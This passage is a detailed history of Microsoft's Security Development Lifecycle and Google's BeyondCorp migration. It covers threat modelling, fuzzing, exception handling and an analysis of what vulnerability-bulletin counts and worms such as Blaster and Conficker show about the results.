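The bulletin also shows that the stoppage protected the next product much better than it protected existing ones, which nearly all of Microsoft's customers were using in March 2003. Lipner had said that a significant number of the changes from the push went into Service Pack 1 for Windows XP, released in 2002. Yet that version still had the unchecked buffer, and Microsoft patched it only in May 2003, after an outside researcher reported the problem. Windows 2000 with its latest service pack had the flaw too. Perhaps the reviewers found the flaw in the new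 server code and never applied the fix to existing products, or perhaps somebody tidied up the code without realising that it was dangerous.

### From an emergency to a rule

A company can't stop work every time it wants safer software. Lipner and Howard (2005) wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the pushes had squeezed tasks that belonged at different stages of development into a few weeks, and had disrupted the product teams' plans and schedules. By February 2002 the server version of Windows was nearly finished, so a reviewer who found a bad design had few easy ways to change it.

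Microsoft nevertheless had one more emergency before it settled on a routine. After new worms struck in 2003, it began work on Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Todd Wanke, who ran the project, tells the story in *Programming Windows*. He expected it to take three months, and the first plan was simply to switch on the firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside, and ship the result. But tests of existing applications with the firewall on complicated that plan. Then came a series of meetings with 30 to 40 people in the room, half of them executives, about which security problems the company could solve soon and which would have to wait. The project took more than a year, and the team worked outside Microsoft's usual hierarchy. (Wanke places an early conversation about it in June or July 2003, when the Blaster worm "had just hit". Blaster appeared in August, so his dates need some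 slack.)

The service pack was a free update, so Microsoft spent that year on a product it could not sell. The engineers who worked on it were also unavailable for Longhorn, the next version of Windows, which did not reach business customers until late 2006, as Windows Vista. Longhorn had many other problems, so security can't be blamed for the whole delay. Still, a year's work on an update for existing customers took more resources than a memo, and it partly corrected the weakness that MS03-007 had exposed.

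The decision to make the new methods permanent was quick by comparison. In 2004, Lipner's group proposed to senior leadership that the SDL become mandatory for essentially everything the company built. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the meeting ended early, after Ballmer said that Microsoft was going to do this and would not discuss it any more. The SDL took effect on 1 July 2004.

In *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner (2010) recalled that winning over the executives had been surprisingly easy, because everyone understood by then what bad things could happen and the pushes had achieved enough for his team to claim that it could deliver. In early 2002, nobody at Microsoft could have proposed a detailed permanent process with much confidence because, as Microsoft put it, the company had no model to rely on. The halt gave it a model and thousands of engineers who had already tried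 it.

The rule covered any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, be used in organisations, or connect to a network. Howard told eWeek that this meant about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped. Products such as stand-alone games for very young children were exempt, but even those were not allowed to weaken the security of the computer they ran on.

### What the SDL asks of a product team

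Every engineer on a covered product has to take a security course each year. Lipner and Howard describe it as typically half a day long, which is too short to make anyone a specialist. In *How Do They Do It?*, Howard says the course is needed because universities teach how security features such as encryption work, but not how to write ordinary features safely. A graduate who understands encryption may still write code with a buffer overrun.

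**An adviser from the start.** When a team begins planning a product, it asks the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The adviser reviews the plans, tells the team what it must achieve before release, and warns its managers if the security work is falling behind. This reduces the chance that the team will discover a serious security problem in the last month, when the pressure to ship is strongest.

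In **threat modelling**, the team goes through the design component by component before writing the code. It identifies what is worth protecting, such as customers' files, and every interface through which someone could reach it. It then lists the possible attacks, estimates how likely each is to do harm, and chooses a countermeasure. According to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), the company first wrote the method down in an internal document in 1999. Engineers use the acronym STRIDE to remember six kinds of threat. The examples below are for a web server that lets staff edit files remotely.

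| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or machine | An outsider logs in as an editor |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a page on its way to the server |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An editor deletes a file, and the server keeps no log |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to the wrong people | A visitor reads an unpublished draft |
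| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of requests crashes the server |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An oversized request lets a visitor take control of the machine |

Lipner and Howard report that their team agreed threat modelling was the most important part of the SDL. They admit that bug counts can't show this, since much of its value lies in preventing bugs from being written. That is reasonable, but it also means that the part of the SDL the team valued most was the hardest for outsiders to check.

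**Reducing the attack surface.** The attack surface is all the code and services that an attacker can reach. Teams have to document it and question every increase. They switch off features that most customers don't need, require a login where they can, and run programs with as few privileges as possible. This protects customers even when the code has flaws, as the table on MS03-007 shows. The restrictions can also annoy customers. Lipner told Stevenson that he had tried to copy his own files to a shared folder on a test version of Windows XP and got an "Access Denied" message, because the new default allowed other machines only to read from the folder.

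Some standard C functions make buffer overruns easy to cause. For example, strcpy copies text to a destination without checking whether it will fit. Under Howard's list, teams can't use strcpy or dozens of similar functions in new code, and must remove them from old code over time. The safer replacement, strcpy_s, requires the programmer to state the size of the destination. Teams must also build their C and C++ programs with the /GS compiler option. Such rules suit a huge company because people don't need good judgement to follow them, and software can check whether they have.

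Microsoft had two main static-analysis tools at this stage, PREfix and PREfast, which read a program without running it and look for patterns that are often mistakes. According to Howard, teams had to fix the security issues that PREfast flagged. He was keen on annotations, which programmers add to tell the tool which number gives the length of a buffer. Without them, the tool treats the number and the buffer as unrelated and can miss an overrun. Lipner and Howard still required people to review code by hand, because the tools of the day missed some kinds of error.

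**Fuzz testing.** A fuzzer takes valid input, such as a picture file, damages it in thousands of ways, and feeds each damaged copy to the program to see whether it crashes. It may swap random bytes or replace a small number with an enormous one. Testers don't have to guess where a bug is, so fuzzing can catch mistakes that reviewers and scanners have missed. But a fuzzer runs for a limited time, so a clean result doesn't prove the program is safe.

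The **security push** began as an emergency measure in 2002 and became a scheduled stage late in development, when the whole team looks for problems together. It mainly targets old code that nobody has touched for the new version. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* advises teams to start with their oldest files, because the company found that a file's age predicted vulnerabilities better than its complexity, length or amount of recent change.

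In the Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is finished, the central security team assesses whether it is ready for customers. The reviewers interview the product team and go through its answers to a questionnaire. They reopen bugs that the team had decided not to fix, in case some were security problems that had been labelled as something else. They also check the software for vulnerabilities recently found in similar products, including competitors'. For a major release, they attack the software themselves or hire outsiders to do it.

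This review is the SDL's release gate, but Lipner and Howard, who founded the SDL, write that it is "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gives the product team and top management an overall picture of the risk. Howard says that at the end "a decision is made" to release the software or rework parts of it, but he doesn't say who makes it. So the central team could certainly hold up a release by finding problems, but it is unclear whether it could overrule a determined vice-president. Lipner and Howard do report that the first such review, on Windows Server 2003, changed the default settings significantly.

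In Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Vista Hacker Speaks*, Paget, a security tester who worked on Vista, described the Bug Bar, a document that classified bugs by type. If a team had not fixed certain types by the time Vista was ready to ship, Microsoft would remove the whole feature. According to the article, "Developers took notice of that clause." This threat was probably more credible than a threat to delay all of Vista, because it penalized only the team that had left the bug in and let everyone else ship on time.

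**Learning from failures.** After each vulnerability in a released product, dedicated staff work out which tool, test or lesson could have caught it. Microsoft used their findings to revise the SDL, at first every six months.

### Resistance from the product teams

Lipner's 2010 slides describe the first version of the SDL as "pretty rough". His group had written it quickly from the experience of the pushes, and most of that experience came from Windows. When the group extended the process to other products, it often heard that the rules were "too Windows-centric", according to Mark Cartwright, a security manager who contributed to Microsoft's anniversary collection. The complaint was fair, because a rule about C functions is little use to a team that writes in a language without them, and a review scheduled months before release makes little sense for an online service that changes every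 week.

The central team responded by letting the requirements vary with the type of product, though it kept a single SDL. For teams that worked in short cycles, it sorted the tasks by how often they had to be done, with the most critical ones required in every cycle. From late 2007 it updated the process once a year instead of twice, which left more time to build tools and get feedback. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner said that his group had not wanted to impose "needless mandates and needless uniformity".

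In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019), Lipner attributed the programme's success mainly to a team that concentrated on helping developers rather than measuring compliance, and to developers who accepted that security was critical. This is partly right, but it leaves out how much Microsoft also measured and enforced compliance. His 2005 paper describes metrics that let teams compare themselves with one another, with totals going to executives. By 2010 the SDL required tools to record each team's compliance. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Howard called the process "absolutely mandatory", on the orders of Gates and Ballmer. Developers probably found the SDL more bearable because of the team's help, but these orders also made it hard to refuse.

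Nearly all of this testimony comes from the people doing the persuading. Product managers who lost a feature to the Bug Bar, or quietly avoided a requirement, had little reason to write a paper about it. The record therefore can't show how often teams got exceptions, or how many treated the questionnaire as a form to fill in. Even the insiders' accounts of the results differ. Howard wrote in about 2005 that products built under the SDL had some 50 to 60 percent fewer security defects, and that the answer to whether it worked was "a resounding Yes!" The joint paper he wrote with Lipner in the same period is the safer guide, because in it they considered it "premature" to make conclusive claims.

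### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

Trustworthy Computing was also a department. Scott Charney, whom Microsoft had hired at the time of the 2002 halt, led it for most of its existence. In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, Microsoft broke the department up. Much of the staff, including those responsible for the SDL, moved into the Cloud and Enterprise division under Scott Guthrie, and policy work went to the legal department. Charney said he had designed the change himself and that it did not mean a loss of commitment. He expected security staff to have more influence working closer to the engineers while keeping their company-wide duties. Critics thought security was losing its independent representation at the top of the company.

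The critics' best argument comes from Lipner and Howard's paper, which appeared nine years earlier. The pair considered a central security team critical to the SDL, partly because it ensured that someone outside the product team did the final review. After 2014, the people responsible for that process reported to an executive who also had to ship cloud products. He could still back them against his own product managers, but a dispute over a release date would now reach him before it reached anyone with no stake in the date.

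Charney's side also has a reasonable argument. The process outlived the department, and Microsoft still describes the SDL as mandatory for all its software products. The old arrangement was also designed for boxed software, which had one release date, so reviewers could check each product before it shipped. A cloud service has new code going live all the time and no final version to review. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud platform, makes a related point in the anniversary collection. Microsoft used to be responsible for writing secure software that customers ran themselves, and in the cloud it also has to run the software securely. Protecting the signing key that Storm-0558 stole was part of this second job, which the engineers of 2002 had hardly needed to think about.

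## How Google moved its staff off the trusted network

Google's trouble in December 2009 also came more from how it ran its own systems than from the code it sold. With BeyondCorp, Google replaced the perimeter network that had let the Aurora intruders get so far. Between 2010 and 2023 it moved its employees to a network that gives them no special access. It did so without halting other work, unlike Microsoft, which had halted Windows development in 2002.

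Most of the detail comes from articles that Google engineers wrote for *;login:*, the magazine of USENIX, an association for people who build and run large computer systems. These engineers worked on BeyondCorp, and by 2017 Google was selling parts of it to other companies. The articles are good evidence of how the migration worked, and the latest one is also good evidence of what went wrong. But they report no figures on break-ins, so they can't show whether Google had fewer of them afterwards.

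### One request to an internal tool

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explained the design with the example of an engineer who opens the code-review tool, where Google's programmers comment on source code and submit changes. Beforehand, Google buys the laptop, which it also manages, and records it in a device inventory. It also installs a certificate, a file that identifies this one machine, in a protected store on the laptop. The certificate doesn't grant access by itself, but it lets other systems look up the laptop's record.

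Suppose the engineer is in a coffee shop. Her request then goes through four steps:

1. The tool's address leads to the access proxy, a server that stands between the internet and Google's internal tools. The laptop presents its certificate.
2. The proxy finds no login, so it redirects her to a sign-in page. She enters her password and a second factor, receives a short-lived token, and returns to the proxy.
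3. The access control engine, the part of the proxy that applies the rules, checks that she belongs to the engineering group and that the laptop is a managed device in good standing. It also checks that she and the laptop both have a high enough trust level.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the tool. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

The engine repeats these checks on every request, not only at login. The same steps apply inside a Google office, because the office network gives her laptop little more than an internet connection. Google ties group membership to personnel records, so an engineer who moves to sales should lose access to the tool automatically.

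An automated service sets the laptop's trust level by reading its record in the inventory. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of trust tiers. Each internal tool has a minimum tier, and a device below that tier can't open the tool. The table is based on the paper's examples.

| State of the laptop | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, fully patched, with consistent records | Tools in the high tiers, if the user's job allows it |
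| Missing some non-critical patches | Some business applications |
| Missing a critical patch, or infected | Only the services that help to repair it |
| Known to be lost or stolen | Nothing |

A device in a high trust tier is less convenient to use because its logins expire sooner and it may have to install the latest operating system update within a few business days. Google therefore tried to give each device the lowest tier that its user's work required. Max Saltonstall, who helped spread BeyondCorp inside Google, said in Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) that a page with the café's menu needs hardly any trust, while a tool that lists critical bugs needs a lot.

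The device inventory caused many of the system's difficulties. It drew on more than 15 sources of data and took in about three million changes a day. One source might list a laptop by its asset tag, another by its hard drive's serial number and another by its network card, and nothing showed that the three records described one machine until some program reported several of the numbers together. Repairs made the records harder to match, because technicians moved parts between laptops. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their tools. Google therefore tested the system continually with made-up device records and gave a very small group of maintainers a way to restore an earlier state of the inventory in an emergency.

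BeyondCorp let Google enforce a new rule on all its staff at once. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes a zero-day vulnerability in plug-ins that came with Google's Chrome browser. Google wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version of Chrome to a page of update instructions, and the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. In 2001 Microsoft could only urge its customers to install the patch against Code Red. Google's task was easier because it owned the laptops, but most companies own their employees' laptops and still can't enforce a rule this quickly.

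### What an intruder could still do

BeyondCorp might not have kept the Aurora intruders out. They used a zero-day, so a laptop they controlled could still have had a valid certificate, every available update and a properly logged-in user. Requests from their software might have passed all the checks. Saltonstall acknowledged a similar risk in the interview, saying that Google's error pages did not always explain a refusal, partly because the request might come from a malicious program on a real employee's machine.

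The design limits the damage from one compromised laptop. An intruder who controls a salesperson's computer can reach only the tools the salesperson is allowed to use from it, and the proxy logs each request so that investigators can read it later. On the old network, the same computer could connect directly to servers all over the company. An engineer's laptop is still an excellent target, because engineers need to read and change source code.

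Cittadini and colleagues also considered what would happen if someone stole the key that Google uses to issue device certificates. The thief could make new certificates, roughly as Storm-0558 later made login tokens with Microsoft's stolen key. They argue that Google would keep control even then, because the access proxy doesn't trust a new certificate until the inventory lists it properly. They base this argument on the design and don't describe a test of it.

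### A second network beside the old one

Google could either leave its staff on the old network and block direct access to one application after another, or build a separate network and move people across. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Migrating to BeyondCorp* that the company rejected the first approach because it would have been hard to coordinate and each block risked stopping somebody's work. Engineers instead built the new network in its final, restricted form and called it Managed Non-Privileged, or MNP. It was "pretty useless" at first, as Saltonstall put it, with no computers on it.

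To prepare for the move, Google spent years installing the equipment and software needed to read a laptop's certificate and assign the machine to a network. The first version of this system copied the existing assignments. It ran for a while only as an audit, so that engineers could compare its results with the old assignments before relying on it.

Google also had to find out what would break in the move, so engineers recorded a sample of traffic on the corporate network and compared it with the new network's rules. This turned up services that Google "thought were long dead" (Saltonstall, 2017, *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*). Forgotten services are a security problem because they add to the attack surface and nobody is patching them.

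A sample could not show whether a particular employee would be able to work after the move, so Google also put a simulator on each computer that applied the new network's rules to everything the computer sent and received. In logging mode, the simulator let all traffic through but recorded what the new network would have blocked. In enforcement mode, it blocked that traffic while the computer was still on the old network.

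Ward and Beyer report that a machine became a candidate when more than 99.9% of its traffic complied with the new rules for 30 days in a row. If the share was above 99.99%, Google switched the simulator to enforcement, and the user could switch it back if something failed. After another 30 days without trouble, the machine was ready for the new network. According to Saltonstall, the system then automatically emailed the owner and queued the machine to move seven days later. Employees with urgent work could use a web page to postpone the move.

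Within a year of starting this automatic process, Google had moved more than half of its computers. The whole project took longer, because that year began only after long preparation and after the browser-based tools were behind the proxy. Google also had an advantage over most companies because it had long preferred tools that run in a browser, which are the easiest kind to put behind a proxy. Shared file servers were harder. Engineers had to move home folders onto employees' own disks, with backups in the cloud, and some computer-aided design programs relied so heavily on shared files that they needed special arrangements.

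The 30-day test could also miss tools that people rarely used. Saltonstall gave the example of an accountant who moves to the new network in June, opens a year-end tool in December and finds that it doesn't work there. The support staff then had to work out whether the cause was an incompatible tool, an outdated laptop or a missing group membership. Google had not foreseen how much they would need software to diagnose these problems, and had to build it along the way.

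The simulator could not complete the migration. New computers had no traffic history, so they started on the old network, and people still on that network could keep creating tools that depended on it. Until then, Google had moved employees only when the evidence showed that they could move safely. It now reversed that rule, one site at a time, to "MNP by default", which put every computer on the new network unless its owner's job involved a tool known not to work there. Windows Server 2003 had applied the same principle by leaving the web server off until somebody asked for it.

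Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp's share of technical support problems fell from 0.8% at first to 0.3%, and that it caused 30% fewer support issues than comparable IT changes at Google. These are the company's own counts, and they leave out anyone who gave up or found a way round the problem. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proxy served about 12 million refusal pages a day. Many of those may have gone to programs that kept retrying, so the figure may overstate how often employees were kept from working. There were still far too many refusals for people to investigate, and Google built a website that told employees why the proxy had refused them and how to fix it.

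### Less work for staff and more for developers

BeyondCorp took a task away from most employees, whereas Microsoft's SDL gave engineers extra tasks that Gates and Ballmer made hard to refuse. Under Google's old system, anyone working outside the office had to start a virtual private network (VPN), a program that connects a distant computer to the company's network as if it were in the building. Once a tool was behind the access proxy, employees could open it from home or an airport the same way they did at their desks. They could behave more securely without caring about security or even knowing that anything had changed.

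The inconvenience fell on the developers who owned the internal tools, all of whom Google required to put their services behind the proxy. According to Cittadini and colleagues, most owners saw this as the fastest way to keep their tools available as the company reduced what people could reach through the network alone. If an owner delayed, fewer and fewer colleagues would be able to open the tool. Osborn and colleagues say Google intended to put the pressure on application developers rather than on the people who used their applications.

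Google also made it easy for developers to comply. Developers wrote their own part of the proxy's settings, a central team tested and released the result, and owners could eventually set up a service in minutes. Without that help, developers would probably have requested many more exemptions.

*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) advises other companies to get executives' support very early, because a mandate lets the project ask other teams for work. Google's leaders gave the project that mandate and a second one, not to stop anyone from working. Saltonstall found the two hard to satisfy together. He estimated that the migration took about as much effort as designing the system, so companies that copy the design may still have much of the work ahead of them.

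Google did use some persuasion. The project team handed out laptop stickers, put up articles in offices and held open hours for questions. New employees needed the most persuading. They kept asking the help desk for VPN access because their previous employers had required it. The designers had expected them to notice that everything already worked without it, which Escobedo and colleagues admit was a mistake. Google added a short explanation to new employees' orientation and a reminder to the VPN request page.

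Google also began to remove VPN access automatically. If someone with a VPN had used it for 45 days only to reach services that worked without one, the system emailed them a warning that their access would end in 30 days, then another a week before it ended. Escobedo and colleagues credit the training with nearly eliminating new employees' confusion.

The easy part of the migration gives little evidence about Google's security culture, because BeyondCorp removed the conflict between security and convenience for most employees. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the time saved on remote access was worth more than the entire cost of the project. The tools that did not fit the new network are better evidence of the culture, because they required somebody to spend money or give something up.

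### The exceptions that would not go away

*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to those tools. Some were commercial programs that couldn't present a certificate to the proxy. Others communicated in ways the proxy didn't handle, or accepted connections only from particular network addresses. Several supported essential work such as financial operations and the physical security of buildings. Google let people who used these tools stay on the old network for the time being.

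Google was too large for anyone to review each case by hand, so full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of kinds of work that were incompatible with the new network. Temporary staff and vendors had to ask through a manager. Support teams could have new categories added to the list. Google also made three exceptions for everyone on the new network, allowing access to printers, SSH (a common way to control a distant computer by typing commands), and the chat servers that engineers used in emergencies.

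After the first success, management support "waned", and work on the remaining cases lacked funding. Google turned off the data analysis that had shown what each employee used. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood less and less why they needed them.

This differs from Google's earlier articles. In 2016 Osborn and colleagues wrote that every exception had an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. In 2017 Peck and colleagues wrote that Google opened temporary holes in the new network only for services with a concrete plan to close them. But in 2023 Gonçalves and colleagues reported that exceptions had lasted much longer than expected and often had no obvious executive owner, and they listed expiry dates among the lessons learned. Some of the difference may come from the kind of exception, since the 2016 article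 was mainly about services and the self-granted exceptions belonged to people. Still, the earlier articles gave the impression that exceptions were under control. In 2019 Tishbi and colleagues also told other companies that Google kept renewing its executives' support. The 2023 article doesn't date the decline, so it may have come before or after that advice.

The later account is more believable on this point because, like Lipner's admissions about the Windows push, it goes against the interests of its source. It reflects badly on a product that Google sells, and Saltonstall, who co-wrote it, had described the migration in 2018 as "mostly complete".

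Managers lost interest, probably because most employees had moved and the exceptions kept everyone else working, so few people had cause to complain. The remaining users were also scattered over so many departments that, according to Gonçalves and colleagues, no executive could have finished the move alone.

The pandemic upset this arrangement because the old network existed only inside Google's offices, which closed in 2020. Some people who depended on it could control their office computers remotely, but others had no suitable equipment. During 2020 and 2021 many support teams turned to the VPN, and Google then withdrew these users' access to the old network and required them to use the VPN in the office as well. The project was meant to get rid of the VPN, and the authors call this a compromise, since a VPN still grants access partly by network. But the old network was worse. Now each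 permitted connection had a known owner, and nobody could come to depend on the old network by accident.

For the rest, Google formed a team of security engineers, support specialists, reliability engineers and programme managers. The team worked with one group of users at a time. It looked for the people who supported that group's tools, agreed and tested a replacement with them, announced a date months ahead, and moved the users over several days. Employees could opt out for a limited time, but they had to tell the team what work required it and, if possible, who supported the tool.

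Teams that could not meet a deadline had a standard procedure for escalating the problem through their managers to the project's sponsor. Some used it to get more time. Large groups whose tools had no official support used it to find a team that would take responsibility for them. If no team would, executives had to decide whether to pay for support or end that kind of work. Without this procedure, the deadlines would probably have led to broken tools or more permanent exceptions.

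By June 2023 Google had closed the three openings and moved its employees off the old network, though some still used the VPN. The authors conclude that it does not work to "wait it out", hoping that teams will eventually update their tools. That seems right for Google, where waiting had let the problem grow. They can't separate the effects of the deadlines, owners and escalation, because the new staff arrived as part of the same effort and the pandemic had already pushed many users off the old network. Still, the contrast with Microsoft is striking, because its May 2024 targets had no deadlines even though many were for 100%, and the last few per cent are usually the hardest.

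### Whether Aurora caused BeyondCorp

Walker presents BeyondCorp as a direct result of Aurora, but two earlier accounts from Google don't name the attack. Ward and Beyer, in the first article, attributed the change to the growing number of employees who worked away from the office, the variety of their devices and the use of cloud services. The closest they came to mentioning Aurora was to write that Google's experience had proved faith in internal networks to be "misplaced". Tishbi and colleagues dated the change of mind to 2011 and listed productivity ahead of security.

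The timing nevertheless supports Walker. Saltonstall dated the start of the project to 2010. According to a conference report reposted on cur.at, Heather Adkins, by then Google's director of security, told an audience in February 2017 that her engineers had thought of a company without network walls seven years earlier, which also points to 2010. Adkins was one of the two people who ran the response to Aurora that winter. Dwyer (2017), in *BeyondCorp Weekly 8*, names her and Rory Ward, the lead author of the 2014 article, as two of BeyondCorp's original architects. The attack probably influenced her thinking a few months later.

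The way Google approved the project also suggests an emergency. According to a press report reproduced in Desai Tech Solutions' *How Google reinvented security and eliminated the need for firewalls* (2017), executives agreed to it without much of a business plan or cost-benefit analysis. A proposal to make remote work more convenient would normally have needed both.

Others linked BeyondCorp to the Aurora attack well before Walker did in 2022. *Farseeing* (2017), by the outside security firm Thinkst, presents BeyondCorp as Google's response to the attack. So does *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, on a website run by ScaleFT, which sold similar products. Neither adds much evidence, because neither came from people who were present at the decision, but they make it unlikely that Walker invented the connection.

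Perhaps the 2014 article doesn't mention Aurora because it was written for network administrators. Google hoped to win them over to the design, and they had remote workers and phones to worry about.

Most plausibly, Aurora got the project started and approved, while the demand for easier remote work shaped it. A company worried only about intruders could have divided its old network into smaller sections, watched them more closely and kept the VPN. Google instead set out to let every employee work from any network without one. The demand for remote work may also explain why support faded when it did. The early stages gave employees something they wanted, but the last stages offered them only better security and some disruption. Looking at what the other companies hit by Aurora did with their networks would test this explanation better, since they had the same shock but not Google's browser-based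 tools.

The evidence linking the attack to Google's other programmes is weaker. DVHardware, relaying a New York Times report, quotes Eric Schmidt as saying that after the attack "our entire attitude changed". According to the report, that change led to a threat analysis group, the new security infrastructure and Project Zero. Walker also says, correctly, that Google launched Project Zero after Aurora, but Google did not announce the team until July 2014, four and a half years later, and many other events in that time could have prompted it. He mentions the Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed attackers, only as part of what Google does today, and neither he nor the relayed report gives its start date. The hiring drive of December 2009 and the start of BeyondCorp in 2010 are much easier to attribute to the attack.

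## What vulnerability and phishing counts show

The engineers behind the SDL and BeyondCorp could describe in detail what they had changed, but they could say much less about whether anyone was safer as a result. Counts are the obvious way to find out. Microsoft counted the security fixes it issued after a product's release. Google has published figures on phishing of its employees and on one class of programming error in Android, its phone operating system.

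### Security bulletins before and after the push

Microsoft announces security fixes in numbered bulletins, such as MS03-007 on the flaw that did not affect Windows Server 2003. In an early 2004 progress report, Gates cited bulletin counts as evidence that the new way of building software was working, and a security engineer repeated the counts on a Microsoft blog.

| Product | What Microsoft compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
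|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server editions | First 320 days on sale, Windows 2000 against Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

For Windows, Microsoft counted only the bulletins it graded critical or important, the top two of its four grades. For SQL Server and Exchange, the comparison is between the periods before and after the update that gave customers the results of the team's security push.

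The engineer was most pleased that Microsoft had issued no bulletins for the new version of IIS in nearly a year, a figure Gates had left out. A year later, Lipner and Howard put the total at one bulletin in two years, for WebDAV, which was off by default. This is probably the most persuasive of Microsoft's early counts, because Code Red had attacked IIS and outsiders had good reason to keep probing it.

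The Windows comparison varies by source. eWeek gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, a drop of 61%. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard said that the newer system had 63% fewer critical or important *vulnerabilities* in its first year. Both figures are well short of the 78% drop in Gates's figures. The extra 45 days in a full year can hardly explain an increase from nine Server 2003 bulletins in 320 days to 24, so Microsoft probably changed its counting rule too. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) gives the period as 292 days, which doesn't explain the difference. Still, all the sources show Server 2003 needing fewer than half as many fixes as Windows 2000.

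### What else moves a bulletin count

A bulletin count depends on how hard people look for flaws. Code Red appeared after the first 320 days of Windows 2000. By 2003 many more people were probably searching Windows for flaws, and if so the real improvement was larger than the drop in bulletins suggests. But few customers had the new system yet, and attackers prefer to study what most people run. MCPmag predicted in April 2003 that servers built under Trustworthy Computing would take several years to make up even half of those in use. The published counts can't separate these effects.

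The SQL Server and Exchange figures have a different weakness, because they compare each product with itself at an earlier date. Researchers may simply have found the easy bugs during each product's first couple of years on the market.

Severity is partly a matter of opinion. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had its four severity grades, so staff later graded the old bulletins by the new rules. Microsoft promised "No trickery" in its 2004 post, and there is no sign of any, but the graders knew which result would please their employer. Microsoft's *Bulletin severity for October bulletins* (2008) mentions one reader who wanted a higher grade for a bulletin and another who wanted a lower grade for the same one.

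Bulletin counts also depend on how fixes are packaged. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, as Darknet Diaries explains, and Microsoft moved to monthly releases in October 2003, according to a timeline in eWeek. That was in the middle of the Server 2003 counting period. Bulletins for all Microsoft products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. In 2003, most Windows customers were still using versions released before the push, so the new process is unlikely to explain all of that year's fall.

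Flaws in old code can also survive a new security process. In 2007 Microsoft fixed a flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors, the small moving pictures that can replace the mouse arrow. The faulty code was already in Windows 2000 and predated the SDL, according to Microsoft's *How did THAT security vulnerability slip through?*, yet it reached Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. In Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*, Howard said that testers had fuzzed the code extensively. But a second copy of a particular header record triggered the bug, and none of their sample files contained one.

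Computerworld reported that an Internet Explorer flaw Microsoft patched in December 2008 had gone unnoticed for at least nine years. The flaw was a timing error, in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. Howard admitted that Microsoft's developers had not been trained to look for this kind of flaw, according to The Register (2008). A 2008 bulletin may therefore record a mistake from the 1990s, and it reveals little about how engineers were working in 2008.

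Outsiders also can't see the flaws that engineers caught before release, as a later post on a Microsoft blog pointed out. This is a fair objection to counting bulletins, although Microsoft raised it less when the numbers were falling. Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010) reproduces part of an interview with Lipner under a headline against judging the company by its number of bulletins. Lipner said the SDL's biggest benefit was that newer products had fewer exploitable vulnerabilities and that those left were harder to exploit. The worms were visible to everyone, so they allow a partial check on that claim.

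### Slammer, Blaster and Conficker

| Worm | Where the flaw was | Microsoft's patch | Had the code been through the new process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | SQL Server 2000 | July 2002 | Not on most victims' machines; the service pack from the push came out the same month |
| Blaster, August 2003 | A Windows service that takes requests from other computers | July 2003 | Yes in Server 2003, which had the flaw; no in the existing copies of Windows 2000 and XP that the worm infected |
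| Conficker, late 2008 | The Windows service for sharing files and printers | October 2008 | Yes in Server 2003, Vista and Server 2008, all of which had the flaw |

Slammer is weak evidence against the push, since it mostly struck copies of SQL Server that their owners had not updated for six months. Blaster is stronger evidence. It exploited a buffer overrun in a service open to the network, and Server 2003 went on sale with that flaw even though some 8,500 people had spent two months looking for exactly this sort of error. Blaster's author had written it to infect only Windows 2000 and XP, so Server 2003 customers escaped the worm, but they still needed the patch.

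Conficker is the best test, because by 2008 the SDL had been compulsory for four years. *MS08-067 Released* (Budd, 2008) says that every supported version of Windows had the flaw the worm exploited, and that Microsoft found it while investigating a small number of targeted attacks on Windows XP. Microsoft issued an emergency patch on 23 October. *The story of Conficker* (Microsoft, 2009) says the worm appeared late that year, so it too infected machines whose owners had not installed a patch.

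Howard explained on the day of the patch how the SDL had missed the flaw, in a blog post copied by 大风 (2008), in *[zz]MS08-067 and the SDL*. The faulty function simplified file paths, for example by removing the ".." that means "go up one folder". Its loop kept recalculating where in memory to write. The programmer had used one of the safer copying functions that the SDL called for, but the loop could still give it the wrong destination and size.

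Howard thought a human reviewer would have needed a lot of skill and luck to notice the bug, and that a tool sensitive enough to catch it would raise too many false alarms. He said "our fuzz tests did not catch this and they should have". The /GS check also failed, because the overflow started before the buffer and could change other memory without touching the marker value.

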